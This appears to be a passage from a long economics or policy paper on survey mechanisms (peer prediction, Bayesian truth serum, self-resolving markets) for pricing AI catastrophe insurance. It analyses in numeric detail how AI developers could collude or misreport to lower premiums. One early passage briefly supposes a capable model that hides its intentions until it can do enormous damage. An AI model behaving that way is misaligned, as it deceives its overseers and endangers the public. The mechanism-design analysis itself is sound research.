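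An AI survey could ask for the probability of a $1 trillion AI-caused loss within ten years, with the options "under 1%", "1% to 5%" and "over 5%". As the side task, respondents could estimate the probability that a single AI failure will cause a confirmed loss above $100 million in the next year. Suppose these estimates average 20% among people who choose "under 1%" and 80% among people who choose "over 5%". The agency scores the estimates with the quadratic rule on a scale of $100,000 and gives equal weight to a respondent's own score and her group's.

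Suppose an expert privately believes that the catastrophe risk is over 5% and that the smaller loss has an 80% chance. She expects her own forecast to score 0.84. If she answers honestly, she expects her group's forecast to score the same, and her payment averages $84,000. If she claims "under 1%", she expects her new group's forecast of 20% to score only 0.48, and her average payment falls to $66,000. The lie costs her $18,000, far more than she could lose under direct scoring for a small error about a rare event. This calculation leaves out whatever a developer would save on its premium.

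The result depends on the link between the two answers. An expert might fear a capable model that hides its intentions until it can do enormous damage, and so expect few smaller accidents. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe over 5% but the risk of the smaller loss at only 20%. With the same groups, she now earns $66,000 by answering honestly and $84,000 by claiming "under 1%", so she gains $18,000 by lying. A sceptic who thinks AI agents are clumsy but harmless would have the opposite problem. A survey about AI risk would probably include people who hold each of these views.

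Cvitanić and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if respondents share a common prior, and if people who give the same answer would make the same choice in the side task while people who give different answers would choose differently. The choices of people who give the same answer can differ slightly, as long as they are closer to each other than to everyone else's. A respondent earns nothing unless at least one other person has chosen each option, so the agency needs more respondents than options. The standard version needs at least two more, which means at least five respondents for three options. But "1% to 5%" covers a fivefold range of premiums, and narrower bands would need more respondents and leave fewer in each group.

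A study in Warsaw shows how hard it is to find a good side task. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, asked the city's residents how much extra tax they would pay each year for solar panels in public spaces. In the side task, residents divided 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a charity that plants forests. The researchers randomly selected a few people from the choice-matching group and set each person's donation at the average chosen by people who had given similar answers about the panels. Someone who exaggerated her support for the panels therefore risked donating more than she wanted.

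The analysis covered 195 people. Those in the choice-matching group offered 300 zloty a year on average, against 198 in the ordinary survey. The method changed the answers, but nobody knows what the residents would actually have paid, so the study cannot show that the choice-matching group answered more honestly. The choice-matching rules were also harder to follow. In that group, 58% said they had definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% of the others.

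Choice-matching could reward honesty here only if residents expected supporters of solar panels to give more to forests. The researchers asked a separate group of 166 people from the same survey panel whether they expected this. Of those who read a short description of the method, only 54% did, a quarter expected the opposite, and the rest saw no connection. Of those who read the full description, 50% expected supporters to give more. In the main survey, the correlation between support and giving was positive but weak, at 0.145.

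Zawojska and Krawczyk think these figures tentatively support their design, but Lehmann, discussing an earlier version of the study, concludes that it did not meet the requirement. Lehmann's reading seems better, because a resident who expected the opposite link had a reason to misstate her answer. Both questions were about paying for the environment, so the link between them was more obvious than any link between next year's AI accidents and a catastrophe. An agency would at least have to test what respondents expect before running the survey, as Zawojska and Krawczyk advise.

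In the standard version of choice-matching, the side task is to predict how the other respondents will answer the main question. The agency therefore does not need to find a related event, and it can pay everyone as soon as the survey closes.

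## Theory: how reports are scored against other reports

The agency can score respondents without observing an outcome if they only have to predict one another's answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in a journal in 2005) proposes peer prediction, which pays for a report according to how well it predicts someone else's. The paper also explains why paying people for matching answers doesn't work. A buyer on eBay who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so she will hide her experience if she earns money by agreeing with the next buyer.

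### Peer prediction

Suppose that 20% of AI model types are dangerous and two developers each test the same type. A test has a 70% chance of raising an alarm if the type is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is not. Everyone knows these figures, but neither developer sees the other's result. Before testing, each has a 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30% chance of an alarm.

A developer that sees an alarm should raise its probability of danger from 20% to 0.14/0.30, or 47%. The chance that its peer also saw an alarm is then 0.47 × 0.7 + 0.53 × 0.2 = 43%. If the developer sees no alarm, its probability of danger falls to about 9%, and the chance that its peer saw one falls to 24%.

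Each developer reports only "alarm" or "no alarm". The agency turns the report into a forecast of the peer's report, 43% after "alarm" and 24% after "no alarm", and scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. With a scale of $100,000 and a fixed fee of $150,000, the payments are:

| Developer's report | Peer reports "alarm" | Peer reports "no alarm" |
|---|---|---|
| "Alarm" | $66,000 | $93,000 |
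| "No alarm" | $8,000 | $122,000 |

A developer that trusts its peer to be honest expects $82,000 from reporting an alarm it saw and $73,000 from hiding it. After a quiet test, it expects $95,000 from reporting honestly and $87,000 from inventing an alarm. The logarithmic rule pays most on average when the forecast matches the developer's real belief about its peer's report, and the agency uses that forecast only if the developer reports honestly. Simply paying developers when their reports match would fail here, because even a developer that saw an alarm thinks its peer probably saw none, so it would expect to earn more by hiding its own.

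The developer only has to trust the agency's calculation and the peer's honesty; it doesn't have to do this arithmetic itself. If both developers always say "no alarm", each collects $122,000, which is a serious weakness when there are only a few firms.

Testing also costs money, and a developer could skip the test and report "no alarm". It would then receive about $88,100 on average, compared with $90,700 if it tests and reports honestly, so on this scale the reward justifies a test that costs up to $2,600. Miller and colleagues prove that the agency can always make testing worthwhile by multiplying the payments. To justify a test that costs $1 million, though, the scale would have to be about $38 million, and the best and worst payments would be about $44 million apart.

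Miller and colleagues also show that an agency with at least three respondents can balance its budget by charging each respondent the score of someone whose result she cannot influence. The payments then add up to zero, so the average respondent earns nothing, but each still gains as much from being honest. Trout's scheme could impose this on developers, who have to take part, but independent experts would have little reason to join.

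The harder problem is that the agency must know the 20%, the 70% and the other 20% in advance. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past reviews, which a website with thousands of film ratings can do. But an agency that already knew how often AI models are dangerous would have little need for the survey.

Wrong figures can also make honesty unprofitable. Suppose the developers all believe that only 5% of such models are dangerous, while the agency still assumes 20%. A developer that sees an alarm then believes there is a 28% chance that its peer sees one too. The agency scores the developer on a forecast of 43% if it reports the alarm and 24% if it hides it. Because 24% is much closer to 28%, the developer earns about $4,800 more by hiding the alarm. In this example, developers hide every alarm if they believe that fewer than about 9% of such models are dangerous.

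### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's truth serum gets the missing figures from the respondents. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. For the answer, she earns

ln(actual share choosing her answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean: the agency multiplies the n predictions together and takes the nth root. For the prediction, she earns the sum, over all the answers, of

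actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)

The prediction score is zero if she predicts every share exactly and negative otherwise. The agency can give it more or less weight.

Suppose the survey asks whether the risk of a catastrophe is "under 1%" or "1% or more". Everyone predicts that 25% will choose "1% or more", but 40% do. That answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and "under 1%" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Since everyone made the same prediction, they all get the same prediction score, 0.40 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.60 × ln(0.75/0.60) = −0.05. If the answer and prediction scores are weighted equally, each person who chose "1% or more" scores 0.42 in total, and each person who chose "under 1%" scores −0.28. These totals add up to zero across all respondents, so the agency would pay a fixed fee on top.

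The rule rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, and each respondent should expect her own honest answer to be one of them. A minority answer can still score badly. If 15% had chosen "1% or more", against a predicted 25%, that answer would have earned ln(0.15/0.25) = −0.51.

Respondents expect the group to underestimate how common their own opinion is, because they treat holding it as evidence that others hold it too. In the running example, a developer with an alarm expects 43% of the others to have one. It knows that others with alarms will also predict 43% and that those without will predict 24%, so it expects the average prediction to be about 33%, which it thinks is too low. A developer without an alarm expects only 24% of the others to have one and expects the average prediction to be about 29%. It therefore thinks the group will underestimate how many developers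 have no alarm.

With a very large number of honest respondents, the answer scores in the running example would be:

| Type of model | Share with alarms | Average predicted share | Score for "alarm" | Score for "no alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 70% | 36% | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Not dangerous | 20% | 27% | −0.31 | 0.11 |

A developer that saw an alarm puts the probability of danger at 47%, so it expects a score of 0.14 from reporting the alarm and −0.28 from hiding it. After a quiet test, it expects 0.04 from reporting truthfully and −0.23 from reporting a false alarm. The agency calculated these scores without knowing how many models are dangerous or how good the tests are.

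### What the theorems assume

The proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium under the Bayesian truth serum requires five conditions, and a survey of AI developers would have trouble meeting most of them.

- Respondents share a common prior. In the example, everyone starts at 20%.
- They update equally, so any two developers that see an alarm arrive at the same 47%. Lehmann calls this impersonal updating.
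- Answers are categorical. The agency has to divide probabilities into bands, and the bands must separate people with different information. A developer at 47% and one at 9% would both choose "1% or more", so that question would miss the alarm completely.
- There are very many respondents. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, call this the method's biggest limitation, because Prelec's proof assumes an infinite number.
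- Respondents have no stake in the result. Lehmann's review covers only people who don't care what happens to their answers, and he notes that people who do care behave very differently and need different mechanisms. A developer whose premium depends on the survey obviously cares.

Peer prediction can do without the large crowd, but in return the agency has to know the common prior.

The running example also assumes that the two tests make independent errors, so two alarms raise the probability of danger to 75%. If both developers bought the same test from the same supplier, the second alarm might add no information, leaving the probability at 47%. The agency would then charge too much if it treated the alarms as independent, even if both developers reported honestly under either rule. An agency that pools the answers therefore needs to know where each developer's evidence came from, which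 is the kind of disclosure Trout hoped to avoid.

### What breaks with six respondents

Suppose the agency uses the Bayesian truth serum with six developers and counts each developer's own answer in the shares. A developer with a quiet test expects roughly one alarm among the other five. If it falsely reports a second alarm, the share of alarms roughly doubles while the average prediction stays about the same, so its false answer looks surprisingly common.

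In the running example, this developer expects an answer score of 0.17 for the false alarm and 0.07 for the truth. The agency cannot remove this advantage by changing the weight on the prediction score, because the false alarm raises that score slightly too. With ten respondents, the truth again has the higher expected answer score, at 0.06 compared with almost zero for the false alarm.

If the agency leaves out each developer's own answer and uses only the other five, a developer that saw an alarm faces an infinite expected loss whether it reports the alarm or hides it, so it has no way to choose. If it reports the alarm, there is an 18% chance that none of the others reports one. The share reporting an alarm is then zero, and the score uses the logarithm of that share, which is minus infinity. The same happens if it hides the alarm and all five of the others report one, which has an 8%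 chance. The agency could cap the loss, but Prelec's proof would no longer apply.

Surveys need more respondents when an answer is rare. Lehmann gives the example of a peer reviewer who expects one reviewer in 16 to recommend a paper. With fewer than 16 respondents, the actual share must be either zero or more than 1/16, so it can never match the prediction. If one expert in 50 has seen something alarming, six respondents are far too few. Trout's survey would ease this problem by including many independent experts, but not for questions that only developers can answer, where the problem is worst.

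### Repairs for small groups

Lehmann describes several rules that work with very few people. They compare each respondent with one or two others instead of measuring how common an answer is.

Witkowski and Parkes published the robust Bayesian truth serum in 2012. It needs three respondents, A, B and C. Each reports "alarm" or "no alarm" and predicts how likely another respondent is to report an alarm. To score A's answer, the agency starts with B's prediction. It moves the prediction up if A reported an alarm and down if A did not, by the distance from B's prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. It then scores the adjusted prediction against C's report with the quadratic rule.

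Suppose B's test was quiet, so B predicts 24%. A's report moves this prediction to 49% if A reports an alarm and to 0% if A reports a quiet test. If A saw an alarm, A's and B's results together imply a 32% chance of an alarm at C, which is closer to 49% than to 0%. If A's test was also quiet, the chance is 22%, which is closer to 0%. On a scale of $100,000, honesty earns A about $7,800 more than lying if it saw an alarm and $2,500 more if it did not. Honesty also earns A more if B saw an alarm, so A doesn't need to know B's prediction. The quadratic rule also pays A for its own prediction, which gives A a reason to make that prediction carefully.

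This removes the need for a crowd, and the agency still doesn't have to know the common prior. However, the respondents must share one, and the question can have only two possible answers. One yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, so it is a poor basis for a premium.

Radanovic and Faltings extended the idea to more than two answers in 2013. A respondent earns money for her answer only if a peer gives the same one. The payment is one divided by the share the peer predicted for that answer, so agreeing on an unexpected answer pays more. After an alarm, a developer expects 0.43/0.43 = 1 from reporting it and 0.57/0.76 = 0.75 from hiding it. After a quiet test, it expects 1 from reporting honestly and 0.24/0.43 = 0.56 from reporting a false alarm.

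This rule requires a common prior, and it requires that nobody be more confident that a peer will give an answer than the people who give that answer themselves. Suppose an expert believes the risk is "over 5%" because of an unpublished test. She is 70% sure that a peer who hasn't seen the test will say "1% to 5%", while people who choose that answer themselves expect only 60% of their peers to agree. Her expected score is 0.70/0.60 = 1.17 if she reports "1% to 5%" and 1 if she reports honestly. Someone with inside information may well be in this position, since she knows both the truth and what everyone else believes.

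Schoenebeck and Yu proposed a different mechanism in 2020, which gives three respondents the roles of expert, source and target. The expert predicts the target's report, sees the source's report and then predicts again. The agency pays both the expert and the source according to the accuracy of the second prediction. The target earns nothing for accuracy, but neither the source nor the target knows which of the two roles it has, so each has a reason to report as if it were the source.

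In the running example, an expert whose own test is quiet first predicts a 24% chance of an alarm at the target. She raises this to 32% if the source reports an alarm and lowers it to 22% if the source reports none. A source that hides an alarm makes her second prediction worse and so loses about $7,600 on average under the logarithmic rule with a scale of $100,000. An agency could choose independent respondents as experts, so that no developer sees a rival's report.

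The expert has to know how much the source's report should change her mind, so this rule depends on the common prior too. It also demands more of respondents than the 2012 and 2013 rules, in which they answer once and leave the calculations to the agency.

Kong and Schoenebeck describe another rule, under which honest reporting scores higher than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. It requires at least seven respondents, so a survey of six developers would be too small.

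### Self-resolving prediction markets

The agency wants a probability of catastrophe, which none of these rules elicits directly. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a rule that does. Respondents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast replaces the outcome. If the last forecast is 80%, the agency pays the other respondents as if the event had happened with probability 80%.

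For each possible outcome, the payment is

final probability × ln(respondent's forecast / previous forecast)

added up over the outcomes. Respondents therefore earn money by moving the forecast towards where it will end up. Suppose the market in the running example starts at 20%, and the first four developers see an alarm, a quiet test and two more alarms. If they are honest, the forecast moves to 47%, 25%, 53% and 80%. If the market eventually closes at 80%, the first developer earns 0.80 × ln(0.47/0.20) + 0.20 × ln(0.53/0.80) = 0.60. The second developer loses 0.44, although it was just as honest, because its quiet test turned out to be misleading.

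The random ending addresses a problem that Miller and colleagues noticed when respondents report in sequence. The last person has nobody to be scored against, so she has no reason to be honest. The person before her then can't rely on her report and also loses the incentive to be honest, and so on back to the first respondent. In the market, nobody knows who will be last, and the last few respondents receive a flat fee.

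The payment rule also gives respondents a reason to exaggerate. Two confident forecasts that roughly agree score better than two uncertain ones that agree exactly, so a developer may want to push later respondents towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that exaggerating stops being profitable once enough independent information arrives afterwards to outweigh it.

The number of respondents needed depends on how well the tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. With the tests in the running example, the formula guarantees honesty if at least 12 more respondents with their own results report after the developer. If a test instead alarms with probability 30% for a dangerous model and 20% for a safe one, the formula requires more than 660. Fewer might be enough, because the formula gives an upper bound on the number needed. But most evidence about AI catastrophes is probably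 closer in strength to this weaker test, and far fewer than 660 people have independent evidence of that kind.

The agency could instead put people it trusts at the end of the market, as Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest. Independent experts could fill those places, but they would need information of their own. Participants must also share a prior, make independent errors and be able to work out from each forecast what the forecaster saw. In the example, every rival can infer from a jump from 20% to 47% that the developer's test raised an alarm, but not what the test found.

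Srinivasan and colleagues warn that very small probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit and that mistakes about them could be catastrophic. They hadn't tested the market on real people when they published the design, and they call such tests the most important next step. The market has an advantage over a single round of answers because respondents can learn from one another before the agency settles on a number.

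### Knowledge that no peer shares

All these rules pay for information only if it helps to predict what other people report. This is a problem for a survey meant to uncover secrets. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its own safety filters has been off for months. The discovery raises its estimate of the risk but has no bearing on its peer's test, so it still puts the chance of an alarm in that test at 30%. Under the peer prediction rule in the running example, it earns about $2,900 more by reporting "no alarm".

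A better payment formula cannot solve this. If the discovery doesn't change what the developer expects others to report, it doesn't change the expected payment for any answer, so whichever answer paid best before still pays best. At most, the agency can make the developer indifferent between revealing the problem and hiding it.

Secrets that some peers share are easier to elicit than secrets that none share, but they are still hard. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects to be compared with ordinary respondents may say Florida, and the others may not bother to look up the answer. In an AI survey, respondents could similarly all base their answers on a well-known benchmark score and agree with one another without looking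 at their own test results.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking people for their own answer and for the answers they expect from less informed people, and paying more for the rarer information. This relies on experts knowing what non-experts believe, which seems reasonable for AI developers. But for a single question, the agency must also know in advance how the different levels of information are related, so it would have to know roughly what kinds of secrets developers have before it could design the payments.

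Trout's sample question suits these rules fairly well because it is about the whole industry. Several developers test similar models, so one developer's results help predict what the others will find. To charge careful companies less, the agency also needs questions about individual companies, such as one about a company's filters. The rules suit those questions badly because the people most likely to have the relevant knowledge are the company's own employees. The agency could score these employees against one another if it could stop them from agreeing on their answers first.

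## Theory: collusion and uninformative reports among a few firms

In the peer prediction example, two developers that always report "no alarm" each collect $122,000 (a logarithmic score of −0.28), while two that report honestly average $90,700 each (−0.59). If one developer's test raises an alarm and it reports this while its peer still reports "no alarm", it earns only $93,000. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives the same report whatever they have seen and nobody gains by deviating.

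Always reporting "alarm" is another uninformative equilibrium, but it pays only $66,000 and would raise premiums, so developers have no reason to choose it. Always reporting "no alarm" lowers premiums. If six developers test the same type of model and all report no alarm, an agency that believes them will cut its probability that the type is dangerous from 20% to less than 0.1%. The survey payment and the premium therefore both reward developers for reporting "no alarm" even when their tests show otherwise.

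Six honest developers would all report "no alarm" about 21% of the time, so a unanimous "no alarm" doesn't prove that anyone lied. Developers can also coordinate on the same answer without discussing it, because the payment table shows which answer pays best. Players in one online experiment settled on such answers just by playing repeatedly.

Trout's preferred rule, the Bayesian truth serum, pays less for silence. If all six developers report "no alarm" and predict that everyone else will, each scores zero. With equal weights on the two parts of the score, honest developers also average zero, so developers lose nothing by staying silent and still save on the premium. However, silence is less stable under this rule. Suppose each developer had predicted that 1% would report an alarm. If just one then did, it would score about 2.5, or $250,000 at $100,000 per point, because its answer would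 be far more common than predicted. The other five would lose about $50,000 each. But the developer would earn this whether or not its test had raised an alarm, so the rule would reward it for departing from the group's silence rather than for telling the truth.

### Paying less for unanimity

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, trace collusion on uninformative reports to comparing each report with only one other. When a question has two possible answers, respondents can then always earn more by all giving one of those answers, whatever they believe, than by being honest. The paper suggests comparing each report with several others and paying most when all but one of those others match it. Honest respondents rarely agree perfectly, so paying little for perfect agreement can make honesty more profitable than this collusion. The method requires at least four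 respondents.

With six developers and the tests in the running example, an agency could pay a developer $37,000 for reporting "no alarm" if exactly one of the other five reports an alarm, and $108,000 for reporting "alarm" if exactly four of the others do too. It would pay each developer a token sum if all six reports matched, and nothing in any other case. If the others are honest, a developer expects to earn $10,000 more by being honest than by lying, whatever its test showed. If all six were honest, they would average about $15,400 each, compared with only the token sum if they all reported "no alarm" regardless of their tests.

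To set these amounts, the agency again has to know how common dangerous models are and how good the tests are. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) need the same knowledge for a similar result in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. For questions with two possible answers, they adjust peer prediction so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium, including the ones Jurca and Faltings left out, in which respondents randomise.

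Developers that can talk beforehand can earn more in total than by all staying silent if one of the six always reports an alarm and the other five never do. Each of the five then has exactly one alarm among its peers and collects $37,000, more than twice the honest average. The sixth collects nothing and would do slightly better by joining the silence, which would leave everyone with the token sum. Jurca and Faltings rely on this kind of reluctance to play an assigned role. They prove that if respondents can assign roles before seeing their signals, no payment rule makes honesty the only equilibrium, but the designer can ensure that any stable alternative leaves at least one respondent worse off than honesty would.

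That protection fails if the developers take turns raising an alarm. Over six yearly surveys, each would collect $37,000 five times and nothing once, or about $31,000 a year, twice what it would earn by reporting honestly. Developers who honestly reported tests of a safe model would also raise roughly one alarm in six, and an agency that believed the coordinated reports would put the probability of danger below 1%.

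The arrangement would also pass a natural check for collusion, which is whether reports disagree less often than honest ones would. Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, show that in their setting reports disagree most when respondents are honest. They use this to adjust the payments from one group of respondents to the next, keeping the version that produces the most disagreement. In the running example, two honest developers disagree 34% of the time and two silent ones never do. With one appointed alarm among six developers, 33% of pairs disagree.

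### Swapping the answers

Developers could also agree to swap the answers, so that each reports "alarm" after a quiet test and "no alarm" after an alarm. Their reports would predict one another just as well as honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that if the agency doesn't know the common prior, no payment rule can guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than an equilibrium in which everyone swaps the answers.

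The proof compares two mirror-image worlds, one where 30% of tests raise alarms and one where 70% do. If all developers in the first world swap their reports, reporting an alarm when there was none and no alarm when there was one, their reports look exactly like honest reports from the second world, so the agency must pay them the same. If honesty always paid more than swapping, honest developers in the first world would earn more than honest developers in the second. By the same argument, those in the second would earn more than those in the first, which is impossible.

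Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it requires so much coordination, but six companies could coordinate more easily than a crowd of strangers. Swapping answers would lower premiums only if alarming evidence were common. In the running example, it would raise the share of alarms reported from 30% to 70%. But if most developers privately put the risk at "over 5%" and few at "under 1%", swapping those two answers would make a dangerous industry look safe. An agency could detect the swap only if it already had some idea of which answer should be common.

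Their own rule, the Disagreement Mechanism, pays relabelling exactly as much as honesty. Any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays less. It works in several steps:

1. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts the answers of the others.
2. The agency divides the respondents into two equal groups. It scores each prediction against a peer in the same group and deducts money when two peers give the same answer but different predictions.
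3. It subtracts the other group's average from each score, so the scores add up to zero.
4. It pays each respondent a bonus that depends on two other people's reports. The bonus is positive if those two gave different answers and different predictions, and negative if they gave the same answer but different predictions.

If every developer reports "no alarm" and predicts that all the others will too, the bonus is zero. Honest developers in the running example would average about $1,400 on a scale of $100,000. The theorem covers as few as three respondents, although Kong and Schoenebeck put the minimum at seven in *An Information Theoretic Framework*.

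With a handful of firms, the weakness is again that they can take different roles. The theorem limits the average advantage of such an equilibrium over honesty to 4√2 × m/√n, where m is the number of possible answers and n the number of respondents. With two answers and six developers, this limit is 4.6, which is more than the whole range of the bonus. An agency would need 12,800 respondents to bring it down to 0.1. Kong and Schoenebeck also describe a case in which taking different roles does beat honesty. In that case there are as many respondents as possible answers, and each respondent always gives a different answer. Six developers could do this in a survey with six risk bands if each always reported a different band.

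### Asking many similar questions

Silence is easier to discourage if developers answer several questions. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule that does this for questions with two answers. A developer earns money for agreeing with a peer about the same model and loses money for agreeing with it about different models. In the running example, two honest developers agree 66% of the time about the same model and 58% of the time about different ones, so each earns an average of $8,000 on a scale of $100,000. Silent developers agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. If both developers swapped all their answers, they would still earn $8,000, and Kong and colleagues note that one dishonest equilibrium under this rule pays as much as honesty.

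The two-answer rule works with a few questions. Shnayder and colleagues, and separately Kong and Schoenebeck, extended it to questions with more than two possible answers, which generally takes many more questions unless the agency already knows how the answers are related. With a very large number of questions, Kong and Schoenebeck's version makes honesty at least as profitable as any other strategy, whatever the other developers do, which no other rule in this section guarantees. But if all the other developers give uninformative answers, every strategy pays the same, and a developer would choose whichever answer lowered its premium.

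A survey covering several models and scenarios could supply plenty of questions. Six developers with three models each, asked about five scenarios, would answer 90 questions in total. However, the questions must be similar in advance, meaning that a respondent who hasn't seen any evidence would consider an alarm equally likely on each. A question about a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks isn't similar in this sense to one about an old model's knowledge of biology.

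Developers could exploit the difference. Suppose half the questions concern new models and half concern retired ones, and all the developers report alarms for the retired models and none for the new ones. Their reports always agree about the same model but agree only half the time about two models chosen at random, so each developer earns $50,000 without looking at any tests. Honest reports would earn each developer $8,000, and the false reports would also lower the premiums on the new models.

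The agency could prevent this by comparing only similar questions, but then it would have far fewer of them. Only 18 of the 90 questions are about any one scenario, and each developer probably has private evidence about only its own three models. The method also needs at least two respondents who have independently examined the same model. It would work much better in a programme where laboratories run a standard set of tests on one another's models than in a survey about secrets.

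### Side payments, repetition and safety contacts

No payment rule can stop a coalition that includes every respondent and can move money between its members. Jurca and Faltings consider this obvious, because the coalition will choose the reports that bring in the most money and compensate any member who loses by them. Under their rule, the five developers that collect $37,000 could pay the one that raises the false alarm without waiting for its turn to end. AI companies buy services from and invest in one another, so a payment of that size would be easy to hide.

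Theoretical results in economics differ on how much collusion hurts a designer in general. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies people who have correlated private information about the value of a public good. If they don't collude, the designer can use the correlation between their reports to reach the fully efficient outcome. Collusion prevents this, although the designer still comes close when the private information is almost perfectly correlated. When people collude, weakly correlated information is little more useful to the designer than uncorrelated information. If the same holds for a risk survey, comparing reports will do little to help the agency against colluding developers, because one company's evidence about catastrophe is probably only weakly correlated with another's.

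Che and Kim (2006) are more optimistic. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* shows that collusion doesn't leave the designer worse off in a large class of cases with risk-neutral participants, including some where their private information is correlated. *Optimal Collusion-Proof Auctions*, from the same year, finds that a seller can often take advantage of what colluding bidders don't know about one another. For example, the seller can do as well as without collusion if at least one bidder doesn't collude.

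Developers can collude more easily than those bidders. A bidding ring has to work out which member values the object most, and its members have reasons to lie to one another about their valuations. Developers that want low premiums can all report "no alarm" without knowing anything about one another's tests.

Repeating the survey every year helps both the colluding developers and the agency. Developers can take turns, and if a company breaks the agreement, the others can punish it by reporting high on questions that affect its fee. The banks that submitted rates for the LIBOR interest-rate benchmark had even more chances to trade favours, because they reported every working day. The agency can look for patterns across surveys. If the developers were honest, three surveys in a row with no alarms, about unrelated types of model, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the agency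 could work this out only if it knew how often honest tests raise alarms.

Developers also have good reasons to share what they find. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to discover its own breaches. Yet Jurca and Faltings prove that once respondents have compared their signals, no payment rule can give all of them a strict incentive to be honest. In the peer prediction example, a developer that knows its peer will truthfully report "no alarm" earns $122,000 by reporting "no alarm" and $93,000 by reporting "alarm". If it knows its peer will report "alarm", it earns $66,000 by reporting "alarm" and $8,000 by reporting "no alarm". In both cases it earns more by copying its peer, whatever its own test showed.

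An agency could ask developers to file their results before discussing them with each other. That might work for a routine test, but with a yearly survey, a developer could have to withhold a warning from other companies for months.

### How well Trout's defences would work

Trout would fine developers heavily for colluding. To deter them, the fine has to exceed the gain from collusion divided by the chance of proving it. If underreporting together saves each developer $1 billion and the agency has a 10% chance of proving it, the fine must exceed $10 billion. A company that could not pay that much would be judgment-proof against the fine as well. And if developers all keep quiet about the risk without discussing it with each other, the agency will probably never prove collusion.

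Fines would do more against appointed roles and side payments, because these schemes require companies to communicate and so leave evidence. Jurca and Faltings likewise expect elaborate schemes to be harder to organise, because the colluders must reveal who they are. Fines would therefore work best alongside a rule like theirs, which pays almost nothing for silence, although developers would still save on their premiums by staying silent.

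Whistleblower rewards have a similar gap if they cover only collusion. An employee may know that her company hid an alarming test result without knowing of any agreement with a rival. The agency could reward her for exposing the false answer, which would work even if the company had acted alone. However, Trout proposes only modest rewards, and many employees own shares in the company they would be exposing. She could also prove a hidden test result much more easily than she could prove that the company believed the risk was 3% when it reported 1%.

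The ban on polling would do little against collusion, because developers don't need a poll to guess that their rivals will report low. The ban also doesn't cover public statements. When prominent people in the industry publish their own estimates, as Christiano did in September 2026, every respondent gets some idea of what others may report. A ban strict enough to protect the payments would also have to cover conversations about test results, and some of those conversations prevent accidents.

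### Outsiders who lack the signal

Trout's best defence against collusion is a large majority of independent respondents. Jurca and Faltings tested how many colluders a payment rule can withstand in 5,000 randomly generated problems with up to 25 respondents. When fewer than a third of respondents colluded and the colluders could not pay one another, a rule that resisted collusion cost almost nothing extra, but above a third the cost rose steeply. To keep six colluding developers below a third of the survey, the agency would need to add at least 13 honest outsiders.

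A payment rule resists collusion, in the sense used here, if honesty pays best whatever the colluders report. Jurca and Faltings prove that no rule can do this when more than half of the respondents collude, because the colluders can then choose reports that offset the honest ones. Weaker guarantees are possible against much larger coalitions. In a survey of four, one honest respondent is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium for the other three if they cannot pay one another. One honest report can also be enough against a coalition that shares its money, but the payments become very large.

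All these results assume that the honest outsiders observe the same kind of signal as the colluders. A buyer of a product can, but an academic who has never had access to an unreleased model cannot. If the agency scores developers only against outsiders who have run the same test, a developer that hides an alarm loses about $8,700 on average on a scale of $100,000, whatever the other developers say.

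Now suppose the outsiders have only public evidence, which raises an alarm for 30% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A developer that sees an alarm in its own test expects 24.7% of outsiders to report one, compared with 20.9% if its test raises no alarm. These forecasts are so close that hiding the alarm costs the developer only about $420. The agency would have to multiply the payments by about 20 to restore the original incentive. If the developer's test result is unrelated to what outsiders see, hiding it costs the developer nothing.

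Mixing developers and outsiders doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agency scores each respondent against one other chosen at random, and the other five developers are silent. A developer that reports an alarm loses $29,000 whenever it is matched with one of those five, so it needs enough matches with honest outsiders to make up for the loss. Seventeen outsiders are enough if they have run the same test, but the agency would need about 340 if they have only the public evidence.

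The agency could give the outsiders access to the developers' models and test results so they could check the developers' answers much better. But developers would have to reveal sensitive details that Trout's survey would let them keep private. An outsider who has seen the alarming test can also report it directly, so the agency would have little need to pay the developer for its answer.

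## Theory: premium savings against the size of the reward

Even without collusion, a developer saves on its premium by underreporting, and Trout proposes "dramatically scaling" the truth-serum payments to outweigh this saving. Larger payments can work if the developer reports a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a test raised an alarm, but they work very badly if it reports a probability, even if the agency could observe the outcome and so had no need for a truth serum.

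### Why a small lie always pays

Let L be the insured loss and r the developer's reported probability of catastrophe. The own-report weight, w, is how much the developer's premium rate changes per unit change in its report. It is 1 if the agency uses only the developer's report, and 1/100 if the agency averages that report with 99 others. The developer therefore controls the part of the premium equal to wLr.

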